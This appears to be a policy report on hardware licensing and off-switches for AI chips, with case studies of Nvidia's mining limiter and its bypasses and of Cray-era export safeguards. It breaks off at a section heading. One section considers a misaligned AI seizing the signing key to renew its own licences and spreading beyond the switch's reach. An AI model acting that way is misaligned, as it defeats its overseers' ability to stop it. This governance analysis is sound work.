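A firmware check is a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing it with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across a new chip. Each block controls a small part of the chip's essential work, such as routing a packet of data left or right, and stops doing it without a current licence.

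Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip sends through the owner to the issuer for signing. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises. Each operation the block permits lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the fragment of work stops. A few stopped fragments are enough to make the chip's results wrong.

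To defeat Petrie's design, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip, rather than defeat a single check, without damaging the working circuits packed around them. Disrupting a block's check with a voltage pulse is unreliable, and the method would have to work on thousands of blocks that run their checks at different times. The blocks also contain no secret to steal, because each holds only the issuer's public key, built into the wiring.

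The circuits are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and a block needs about 40,000 transistors in all. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Ansari thinks that budget is tight, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a circuit against eavesdropping on its power use takes extra space and design effort. But even if each block quadrupled in size, together they would take up only 2% of the chip. The harder problem is fitting the blocks into a fast processor without delaying the work around them. Petrie concedes that this could complicate the physical design, and that faulty blocks could stop a legitimate owner's chip from working.

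Repetition protects against physical attack, but much less against a flaw that every block shares, such as a mistake in the signature check, because one discovery would defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including blocks that would resist a quantum computer and some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence would reveal the 50 bits that the block had requested. Petrie estimates that an owner who had saved five years of licences would know about half the secret bits but would still need about a year of guessing to forge another licence.

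Every block adds to the data a chip must send at each renewal. Petrie estimates that the random numbers total roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. For 100,000 chips, that is 16 gigabytes per renewal, all of which would have to leave a building that the owner may have disconnected from the internet to keep its models from leaking.

### Permissions tied to a use or a place

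The FlexHEG designers considered licences for particular activities as well as for the whole chip. A developer might need a licence only for a very large training run, and receive it after passing an audit. Without the licence, the guarantee processor would block that run but allow other work.

For licences that cover the whole chip, they suggest a baseline of computations that the chip always permits. It could include specific programs that the authorities had signed as safe, and any work on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, provided the group had little bandwidth to the outside. They compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because it limits what the issuer can take away. They acknowledge that a loophole in the baseline would be permanent, since nobody could force owners to update it.

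In 5G CATS, the radio-based location check from Texas A&M University, a lock on the chip allows computing only while the chip has a valid lease. The regulator's computer sends a signed lease with an expiry time each time the chip passes a timing check that confirms it is in the right place. The chip stops if it fails its checks or if someone cuts the radio link, and resumes when it next passes.

PowerCATS, the power-line design, erased the chip's key after a failed check, so the chip could never start again. Rajaraman and colleagues replaced erasure with leases because even a legitimate chip sometimes misses the time limit.

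### How often honest chips would stop

Rajaraman and colleagues set the limit so that an honest chip misses one check in a thousand. The chance that it passes all 1,000 checks is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so a rule that erased the key after one miss would disable about 63% of honest chips within 1,000 checks. Their replay of simulated timings was consistent with this, disabling 11 of 20 honest chips.

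The replacement rule flags a chip that misses nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip averages one miss in 1,000 checks, so if misses are independent, the chance of nine or more is about one in a million. But the regulator's computer applies the rule after every check, so the chance that an honest chip newly reaches nine misses at some point during 1,000 checks is higher, about nine in a million.

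With hourly checks, 1,000 checks take about six weeks. A regulator monitoring a million compliant chips would then wrongly flag about 80 a year. Ordinary breakdowns would cause far more work. At one American supercomputing centre's annual failure rate of 0.45%, 4,500 of those chips would fail each year.

The weak assumption is that missed checks are independent. If a site's radio cell failed for nine hours, every chip there would miss nine checks in a row, and the rule would flag them all. Rajaraman and colleagues found no clustering of misses, but their simulated cell had no outages.

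The length of the lease matters at least as much as the flagging rule. In the replay, each lease lasted until the next check, so one miss stopped a chip for one interval. At a site with 100,000 chips, about 100 would be stopped at any moment. That is a trivial loss for a data centre answering users' questions, but it could be ruinous for a training run in which all the chips work in step, because the others may have to wait.

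A longer lease easily fixes this. If a lease covered three checks, a chip would stop only after missing three in a row, which happens to a legitimately used chip about once in a billion checks. The site would then lose a chip about once every 10,000 hours, or 14 months.

Longer leases also help a smuggler who uses a relay. In the simulations, a chip behind a 150 km relay missed 27% of its checks. It would lose about a quarter of its computing time under one-check leases but only about 2% under three-check leases. The flag would catch it after about 33 checks. The regulator's response would then matter more than the lease, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave that decision to policy.

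Petrie proposes licences that last for days to cover outages, with satellite links or physical delivery as a fallback. This suits export control, where a diverted chip that runs for a few more days does little harm.

### Feature licences that customers already buy

None of these designs exists as a working chip. In April 2026 Ansari listed embedded off-switches and remote disablement among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. 5G CATS applied its lease rule to simulated timings. Petrie thought chips could have the firmware version within a year, but it too remains a design.

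*LLA*, a related design from late 2025, protects a model's owner. It adds locking units to the output of an AI chip's arithmetic circuits and scrambles a finished model to match, so the model gives much worse results with the wrong key. The key acts as a licence for that model, but a chip without it could still run any other program, so the design would not stop a smuggled chip from working.

Selling licences for hardware features is ordinary business. Intel ships some Xeon server processors with certain functions locked, and buyers can pay to unlock them after purchase through Intel On Demand. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system that a company has deployed, and the RAND report compares its own scheme to it.

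The comparison with Intel is less useful for judging security. Intel locks a few extra functions and leaves the rest of the processor working. Its customers are mostly companies that sign contracts and want support, so Intel can sue those that cheat or stop doing business with them. A smuggler has no contract to lose and would be trying to unlock the entire chip, which is worth tens of thousands of dollars.

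Cisco, which makes network equipment, chooses to enforce most of its licences lightly. According to Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy*, customers can start using most licensed features at once and report their use later. Only export-controlled features, and a class that Cisco calls enforced, need its authorisation first. If equipment has no outside connection, customers can copy codes by hand between the device and Cisco's website. The paperwork for offline licensing is therefore manageable, at least for small numbers of devices. For more than about 30 devices, Cisco recommends a licence server on the customer's own premises.

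Intel earns money from its locks, but an AI chip maker would earn none from an operating licence, and in August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise to exempt chips with them from new export restrictions. Petrie suggested a similar bargain, in which licensing would allow sales that export rules otherwise forbid. Such a bargain would appeal most to a vendor shut out of a large market, and least to one that could sell all its chips in other markets.

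### How long unlicensed chips would dominate

Suppose a vendor did agree. A feature in new chips leaves the old ones untouched, so its reach depends on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. Petrie cites an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of Nvidia's computing power doubles every ten months, which is growth of 2.3-fold a year. Take 2.5-fold as a round figure, and assume that every new chip has the feature and nobody retires an old one. After n years of sales, the old chips' share of the total is

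1 / 2.5<sup>n</sup>

which is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

These shares count from the day the first licensed chip goes on sale. Petrie estimated that firmware would take up to a year to develop and new circuits two to four years. A late start delays the first licensed chips and gives the stock of unlicensed chips more time to grow.

| Time to develop | Unlicensed computing power when sales begin (today = 1) | Falls to 40% of the total | Falls to 16% | Falls to 6% |
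|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| 4 years | 39 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |

Old chips would remain even as their share of total computing power fell. On the four-year timetable, they would make up 6% of the total in year seven, but that 6% would be 39 times all the computing power installed today. This stock would matter less each year if AI developers kept needing larger training runs, but better algorithms counteract this by letting older chips produce more capable models. Slower growth would also lengthen the timetable. At 1.5-fold a year, old chips would still supply 30% of the total after three years of sales.

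A firmware update could shorten this by reaching chips already sold, if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests that BIS could make the update a condition of easier approval for future purchases, or that vendors could require it to keep a warranty valid. Large cloud companies might comply, since they buy new chips constantly. Someone holding smuggled chips has no warranty and would leave the old firmware in place.

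The most generous assumption is that every new chip has the feature. Huawei's chips would have it only if China required it. A buyer who disliked licences would have a reason to prefer Huawei's chips, or to pay extra for second-hand chips without the lock.

### Who holds the signing key

Whoever can sign licences can stop every licensed chip by not renewing them. Petrie argues that the vendor should not have this power, because fear of bad publicity would make it hesitate to refuse a customer. He would have the regulator decide who gets licences and let the vendor distribute them from its existing servers.

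The vendor still has power over the chips even when it no longer issues the licences. In the firmware design, the vendor signs the firmware that contains the licence check. A thief with the vendor's signing key, or an employee who slipped in a back door, could release a version that ignored licences, so the regulator has to trust the vendor's key as much as its own. In the embedded design, the check is built into the circuits, so a firmware key would not unlock it, and the danger moves to the design stage. Petrie would have auditors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved plans.

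If the American government alone held the key, every foreign buyer would depend on its continuing goodwill. Ansari contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where the IAEA works with states' consent and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. A government could threaten to disable chips in a trade dispute even if it never did so.

Sharing the key among several states would spread the power. The FlexHEG designers mention licences that any one of a group of governments could sign, and licences that need a majority or all of them. Petrie suggests two-thirds. The choice involves an exact trade-off. If n states hold keys and a licence needs t signatures, then t states acting together can license anything, and n − t + 1 states can stop the chips by refusing to sign. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so any rule that makes a licence harder to forge makes it easier to block. With nine states:

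| Signatures needed | Stolen keys that would let a thief issue licences | Refusals that would stop the chips | Lost keys the system can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Majority (5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Two-thirds (6) | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| All 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Export control and a treaty call for different signature rules. Accepting any one signature protects buyers from coercion, but it would let a single friendly government license smuggled chips. If all nine signatures are required, each state could stop the others' computers by refusing to sign. A majority or two-thirds rule avoids both extremes, but blocs of allies could still form. Ansari notes that nobody has built such a system or settled what happens when a signatory fails to answer.

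A thief who obtained enough keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips. In the embedded design, the public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody could replace them on chips already sold. Stolen keys would therefore unlock their batch permanently. In the earlier design, a firmware update could replace a key, but only on chips whose owners chose to install the update.

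Destroying the keys would be just as serious, because every chip that depended on them would stop permanently when its last licence ran out. Keeping encrypted copies in several countries would prevent this, though each copy is another target for thieves.

The embedded design also requires the issuer to use its most sensitive secret, the signing key, constantly. Petrie calculates that a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks and renewing twice a day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. A key kept in a vault and used once a month would be easier to protect. O'Gara and colleagues say it is an open question how to handle licences for hundreds of thousands of chips.

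The FlexHEG designers suggest a way to check the authorities that issue licences. A licence itself proves that someone issued it, so a public record of licences could expose an authority that favoured its friends. Proving that an authority has not issued a licence is harder but would be valuable in a treaty, because one state could then show another that a group of chips was idle without admitting inspectors.

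### Whether a licence could stop a dangerous AI system

If a developer lost control of an AI system running on licensed chips but still controlled the building, it could stop the system faster by cutting the power than by waiting for a licence to expire. Petrie himself calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward method. Licences help when the chips' owner refuses to act or when nobody knows where the chips are.

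Withholding renewals would stop chips slowly. If eight-day licences were issued at staggered times, half the chips would still be running after four days. A large training run might fail early, as the first chips dropped out, but a finished model needs far fewer chips to run and could continue until nearly the last licence expired. Stockpiled licences would keep chips running longer. Hourly licences would stop chips much faster, but a network fault lasting a few hours would stop honest customers' chips too.

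Someone also has to notice the danger, because a licence that covers a whole chip applies to any program the chip runs. The FlexHEG designers note that a chip cannot detect malicious intent, and that developers cannot yet define most safety properties precisely enough for a device to check. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only approved workloads or specific models. Until then, the regulator would depend on reports from developers, evaluators or employees to decide when to withhold a licence, and from whom.

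The choice is harder if the AI system has been copied. If it had spread to other data centres, the issuer would have to stop every chip that might be running it, perhaps including those of hospitals and banks. If the model's files had reached the public, anyone could run it on older chips without the feature, and the roll-out arithmetic implies that enough of those chips would remain for many years. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher ask how far AI systems can spread before an off-switch becomes unworkable, and give the public release of a model as an example of what might make it so.

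They also ask how to protect the switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose aims conflict with those of its developers. An AI system that gained access to the signing key could renew its own licences while withholding them from everyone else. Requiring signatures from several organisations with separate computers would make this harder. Having a person approve each licence would also help, which is feasible for monthly licences but impossible for 230,000 signatures a second.

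Licences are more promising as a way to prevent a dangerous system from being built. If new training runs above a certain size needed a licence granted after an audit, a regulator could refuse at the start, when the developer still had control and a delay of a few days would do little harm. Each chip would have to recognise a large training run and add up its own share of the work, which neither of Petrie's designs attempts.

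## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

Nvidia has already sold GPUs that detect one kind of work and slow it down. In February 2021 it began limiting how fast new gaming cards could mine Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and it later labelled these cards Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Miners regained part of the lost speed within months, and within about a year they had regained all of it on most cards.

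### Why Nvidia restricted its own product

Computers mined Ethereum by guessing numbers until one satisfied a rule, and the network paid whoever found it. Each guess was called a hash, so a card's income depended on its hash rate, usually measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Gaming GPUs were good at this. In early 2021 Nvidia's RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and gamers found empty shelves and inflated prices.

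Nvidia said it wanted its cards to reach gamers. Smith and Cutress also saw commercial reasons. Nvidia could sell every card it made, so it would lose little by turning miners away, while a long shortage might drive off the gamers it would depend on after the boom. Nvidia had also been hurt when the previous boom ended and miners sold off their used cards.

Nvidia launched separate mining cards, called CMPs, alongside the limit. They were a poor purchase because they had no display outputs, so miners could not later resell them to gamers. They were also inefficient. The best of them, the 90HX, reached 86 MH/s on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 gaming card reached 98 MH/s on 224 watts. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) put Nvidia's mining-specific sales at $150 million in the first quarter of 2021, but a year later PC Perspective's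 *NVIDIA’s Crypto Calamity* (2022) judged that the cards had never sold well.

Nvidia took a very different view of restrictions in 2025, comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Owners could not control the mining limit either, but nobody could trigger it after the sale, and games ran as before. The limit also favoured the customers Nvidia most wanted to keep, whereas a kill switch might put off buyers abroad.

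### Recognising Ethereum and halving its speed

Nvidia first applied the limit to the RTX 3060, a mid-range card released on 25 February 2021. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver (the software a computer uses to control it) detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around half.

Nvidia did not publish the list of attributes, but Ethereum mining was easy to recognize. Every miner had to run the same public calculation, which constantly read from random places in a table of several gigabytes. If a miner had changed the calculation to disguise it, the network would have rejected the answers.

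The first version of the limiter took time to react. TechPowerUp describes tests in which an early card started at 40 MH/s and then slowed down, while a revised one ran at about 21 MH/s from the start. The limiter also checked for signs of a mining machine, such as a card with no monitor attached or with only a narrow connection to the computer.

To enforce the limit, the driver detected mining, the card's firmware checked the driver, and the chip took part in what Nvidia called a "secure handshake" with both. Signature checks made the card reject altered drivers and firmware, much as secure boot does on an AI chip. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported before the launch that, according to Nvidia, users could not remove the limiter. Smith and Cutress were sceptical, because miners would need only one hacked driver to remove the limit from every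 RTX 3060.

### Nvidia lifts its own limit

| Date | Event | Ethereum speed on affected cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the full limiter | Up to 100% |
| May 2021 | Nvidia repairs the limit on new RTX 3060s and extends it to three other models | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner partly defeats the limit | Up to 70% |
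| February 2022 | Hackers who breached Nvidia demand the limiter's removal | No change |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash, a mining company, announces a full unlock | 100% on most models |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash extends its unlock to the newest version of the limiter | 90% |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | None |
| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limiter from its drivers | 100%, with no Ethereum left to mine |

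The first widely reported crack was false. On 10 March 2021, an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot suggesting that Chinese miners had beaten the limiter. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) debunked the claim two days later.

At about the same time, Nvidia accidentally defeated the limiter with a test driver, version 470.05. Notebookcheck reported that the driver let the RTX 3060 mine at 45 to 50 MH/s, compared with about 25 MH/s under the limit. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia said that it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver, but others had already copied it. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely.

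The faulty driver did less damage than it might have, because it ran on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some of the checks for mining machines still worked. Nvidia could fix only the cards it had not yet sold. From mid-May, new RTX 3060s required a later driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse in each new chip so that it would reject older firmware. Cards from about the first eleven weeks of sales would still run the faulty driver.

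In late May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" on the box. Wuebbling wrote for the company in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already sold would keep their full mining speed. The RTX 3080 had by then been on sale without a limit for eight months.

### Mining software and stolen files

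By August a new release of NBMiner ran limited cards at up to 70% of full speed, according to KitGuru's *Mining software devs chip away at Nvidia RTX 30 LHR performance limitations*. A miner whose card had been running at 50% could earn 40% more from it. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Demand for such tools was strong enough that someone distributed a fake one containing malware.

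On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered that intruders had entered its network. It later confirmed that the hacking group Lapsus$ had stolen company data, according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. The group claimed to have a terabyte of data, including schematics, drivers and firmware. Forkast reported that the group threatened to publish the files unless Nvidia issued an update removing the mining limit, and that it also offered to sell its own tool for bypassing the limit. Lapsus$ then threatened to publish Nvidia's chip designs unless the company made its drivers open source by 4 March, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*.

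The full unlock came ten weeks after the breach, but the timing alone does not show that the stolen files helped. Tom's Hardware tested the unlock, found that it worked and credited NiceHash. Nvidia kept the limiter in its drivers for another seven months.

Two NiceHash releases, twelve days apart, worked around the limiter on nearly the whole range of affected cards. The second let cards with the newest version of the limiter, which Nvidia used on only two models, mine at 90% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

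On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers the following month without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted the removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock. Nvidia could also drop its voluntary tracking of AI chips without announcing it.

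### Did the limit help gamers?

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the cards with the mining limit were effective in easing the shortage for gamers, according to ForkLog. NiceHash said the limit "did not discourage miners at all", and some miners agreed, Notebookcheck reported. Both companies had an interest in their answers, since Nvidia was defending its policy and NiceHash made its money from miners.

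The limit probably had a modest effect. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit made about $5 a day in profit, so at its list price of $329 it would have paid for itself in about 66 days. At half speed it would have taken more than four months, which was still a good investment if Ethereum's price held. One miner told Notebookcheck that he had bought limited cards because resellers had taken everything else. A limit that halves the return works best when buyers have an unrestricted alternative, which they often lacked in 2021.

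Graphics card prices fell steadily from at least the start of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*. By then miners had been running limited cards at up to 70% of their full mining speed for months, so the limiter is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

### What AI chip designers can learn

Ethereum mining was easier for Nvidia to recognise than forbidden AI training would be for a regulator, because miners could not change Ethereum's calculation, whereas disguised training already gets past some data-centre classifiers. The limiter still failed, so an AI chip that slowed only forbidden training would need both better recognition and better protection.

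Slowing a chip is easier than deciding when to slow it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated ways of restricting an Nvidia A100's memory system while it ran a language model. Cutting the shared cache, which is fast memory on the chip, to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mostly slowed the writing instead. The circuits would be tiny, but some other system would have to decide when to use them.

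The mining case also shows that a bypass can spread quickly when owners profit from it. Smith estimated that removing the limit from 1,000 RTX 3060s was worth about $2,500 a day. Makers of mining programs also profited, typically by keeping a small share of what their users mined. Unlocking AI chips could be far more profitable. If 10,000 smuggled chips were worth $30,000 each when working, unlocking them all would restore $300 million in value.

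Each unlock was a download, so reusing it on another card cost almost nothing. In an essay on hardware controls for AI, Rohlf (2024) notes that an attack could cost significantly more if attackers had to extract a different secret from each chip. He also expects attackers to put far more resources into defeating export controls than anyone has spent on unlocking iPhones.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. Profits from Ethereum mining gave people a similar incentive to find flaws in the RTX 3060's mining limit, but only after Nvidia had put the card on sale.

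Nvidia's accidental release is the most worrying precedent for firmware-enforced licences, because one wrongly signed version could unlock every chip that accepted it. Petrie's proposed embedded blocks avoid this weakness, but a breach like Nvidia's would threaten either design, because stolen firmware code or circuit plans would help attackers look for flaws.

### Where AI chips differ from gaming cards

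Gaming cards never had to prove to Nvidia which software they were running, so the company could not use such checks to find RTX 3060s with the faulty driver, 470.05. An AI chip that answers regular attestation requests could reveal that it was running a faulty version, and the vendor or regulator could then refuse to clear it until the owner updated. This works only for chips that report, so a smuggled chip kept offline would be as hard to correct as a miner's card.

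Miners also faced little legal risk. NiceHash advertised its unlock on Twitter under its own name. A large cloud company that bypassed a control on its AI chips could be prosecuted and lose future supplies, though these threats would do little to deter a smuggler.

Graphics cards mine independently, so when one card in a farm of 1,000 crashes, the others keep mining. Chips training a large model work in step, so an unreliable bypass would disrupt them much more. If it made each chip crash once every 1,000 hours, a group of 10,000 would have a crash every six minutes on average. The group's operator would also need working network software, spare parts and fixes, which are harder to get without the vendor's support.

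That protection is weaker for inference. A server with eight GPUs can run many useful models by itself, and a crash interrupts only the users on that machine. An imperfect unlock could therefore be almost as valuable to someone running trained models on smuggled chips as it was to a miner.

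## Supercomputers and machine tools sold with built-in or on-site controls

The first owners of supercomputers relied on the maker almost daily, whereas an Ethereum miner could run a gaming card for years without help from Nvidia. In the late 1970s Cray Research, the leading American maker, assigned about 2.4 engineers and a software analyst to each Cray-1, according to Clark's *Cray Customer Service*. Clark, who worked for the company for nearly 36 years, explains that the design put speed ahead of reliability. The engineers usually stopped the machine for about four hours a week to test it, and they kept on site at least one spare of each of its 113 types of circuit module.

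From the 1980s, the US government restricted how foreign customers used supercomputers, which could help design nuclear weapons as well as forecast the weather. Makers of machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts, later built in a detector that locks the machine when someone moves it.

### Guarding a weather computer in India

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only countries that made supercomputers, negotiated a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan for sales to most other countries. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, Johnston (1998) judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s. The machines were large and few, and a buyer who got one secretly would have struggled to run it without the vendor's help.

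India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American negotiators asked for American operators and the right to make surprise inspections, and India objected that both infringed its sovereignty. By December 1986 the United States had apparently dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In October 1987 the two governments signed an agreement for a $20 million Cray XMP-14, which had one processor, though India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24 (Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The Indian government told parliament that Washington did not consider the larger model "releasable" (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987).

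Clark recalls that the export licence required physical security, so the weather centre paid for a platoon of soldiers to guard the building. NDTV reports that Cray also monitored the machine for misuse. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. American licences also prevented a second-hand market by requiring Cray to destroy any exported machine that a customer retired, unless it went to a museum.

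In 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre, because of the restrictions, had refused scientists who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials cited the incident as proof that the safeguards worked (Auerbach 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). But those scientists had asked openly, and a weather scientist who quietly ran a weapons program would have been much harder to notice.

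Hong Kong's weather observatory accepted similar terms for a later Cray, the SV1. Cameras monitored the machine 24 hours a day, and only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. Tech Monitor quotes a senior forecaster, Chan Chik-cheung, who was not among them and said he could see the machine but not touch it.

### A safeguard plan on paper

The US government eventually wrote its conditions into a standard document that the buyer signed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the text as amended in 2006. The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, and not to upgrade it or pass it on without permission. Software must record who uses the computer and limit how much they use it. The buyer's security staff must monitor the machine round the clock, inspect the logs,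 remove any program that breaks the licence conditions, and keep two years of records. Nobody may use the computer remotely without the bureau's permission. American officials may inspect the computer, including its programs and logs, at short notice.

This is a form of usage metering, but the buyer's own employees keep the records. The plan therefore suits a buyer who wants to comply and has to prevent misuse by staff or visitors. If the buyer wants to cheat, the logs are of little use unless inspectors visit often and know what to look for.

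Safeguards were also harder to apply at an open institution. When Israeli universities sought American computers in the 1990s, Cray argued that a bomb designer would not risk exposing secret data on an open network. An American official who opposed the sale answered that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The Department of Energy sided with Cray on the large machine but voted against several smaller ones, because scientists could use a small computer in their own department to work on weapons with less risk of detection.

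Buyers can be least able to accept inspectors at their most secret sites. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that in October 1995 experts from five federal agencies voted against selling a Cray supercomputer to Israel's Ministry of Defence because it was going to a secret site, but the government later approved the sale.

Engineers were also working on controls inside the computer. By 1994, one American project was a modified operating system that would stop the computer from running unless the manufacturer supplied an update at fixed times. The expiring licences that researchers now propose for AI chips would work in much the same way. Another project would have let the computer run only approved programs. Neither had been shown to be both cheap and hard to circumvent, and officials doubted that customers would adopt them widely.

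### What checks after delivery found

In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how officials followed up these sales. After delivery, an American official might visit the buyer to confirm that the computer was there. GAO found that these visits could show that nobody had moved the machine, but not how its owner was using it. Experts from the nuclear weapons laboratories told the auditors that a user could easily conceal a computer's purpose. The visiting officials had no training in computers, and properly examining the machine's internal data would have been costly and intrusive.

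The stricter safeguards were mostly not put into practice. Licences could provide for short-notice inspections, log reviews and remote electronic monitoring. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and no longer read logs, though they might have in the past. They considered the exporter responsible for supervising the safeguard plans. The exporter's engineers were often the only Americans who saw the machine regularly, but the exporter also wanted more orders from the customer.

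A 1997 law required the Commerce Department to check every computer above a set speed that was exported to countries such as Russia, China and India. Embassy staff had made only 20 such checks in the previous three calendar years, and special teams had made another 19 visits during 1997. GAO's second *Export Controls* report, from 1999, found that Commerce had checked 104 of the 390 computers the law covered in fiscal year 1998, or 27%. All 104 passed. Another check, then incomplete, found that two computers might have gone to a military user.

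The perfect record of the completed checks is weaker evidence than it looks, because inspectors could not choose freely where to go. Of the 286 unchecked computers, 187 had gone to China, which refused American visits until June 1998. The Commerce Department thought it pointless to ask to see machines delivered before then. Even Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials inspect, but made the checks themselves and passed on the results.

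Officials also had trouble learning who the users were. Exporters had to report the buyer of each machine, but GAO found that one company named a single reseller although it used several. Another listed the purpose of some foreign sales as "resale". Location checks for AI chips would have the same problem if nobody recorded where a reseller had sent the chips.

### Weapons laboratories buy without a licence

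In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules, letting exporters decide for themselves whether most sales to Russia and China needed a licence. The rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A seller needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on weapons of mass destruction, but only above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian. Approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Safeguard plans came with licences, so a computer that needed no licence usually had no plan.

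Late in 1996 the administration was considering requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell computers to Russia's atomic energy ministry, which it eventually refused. But in February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained American machines without a licence. Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray the year before, had sold them to the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. In *Testimony* to Congress, Milhollin (1997) put the number at four. Each could perform about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military buyer, and GAO calculated that together they might reach 9,000 or even 14,000.

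Silicon Graphics said that the Russians had described the purpose as environmental science, and its chief executive called the company naive. But Johnston notes that a Commerce Department directory, published in 1995 to help exporters recognise Russian military sites, listed the laboratory as a designer of nuclear weapons. The laboratory also described itself this way on its website. Milhollin, who campaigned for tighter controls, told Congress that an exporter made money if it "closes its eyes and holds its nose". He added that the public would probably never have heard of the sale if Mikhailov had not boasted.

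GAO reported that 17 computers had been illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. In another case, a reseller in Hong Kong supplied a Sun Microsystems computer to a buyer in China with military links. The buyer's stated purpose turned out to be false, and Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

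China also bought many machines lawfully, because the seller only had to believe the user was civilian. In April 1997 the head of American export controls testified that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. One computer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had 32 linked processors, and critics feared weapons designers could use it.

The Russian buyers obtained their computers without a licence, so no operating safeguard plan applied, though one might have made the computers less useful to a weapons laboratory. Built-in controls could have helped only if the maker had fitted them to every computer it sold, including those that seemed to be going to harmless customers.

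### Ordinary computers overtake the threshold

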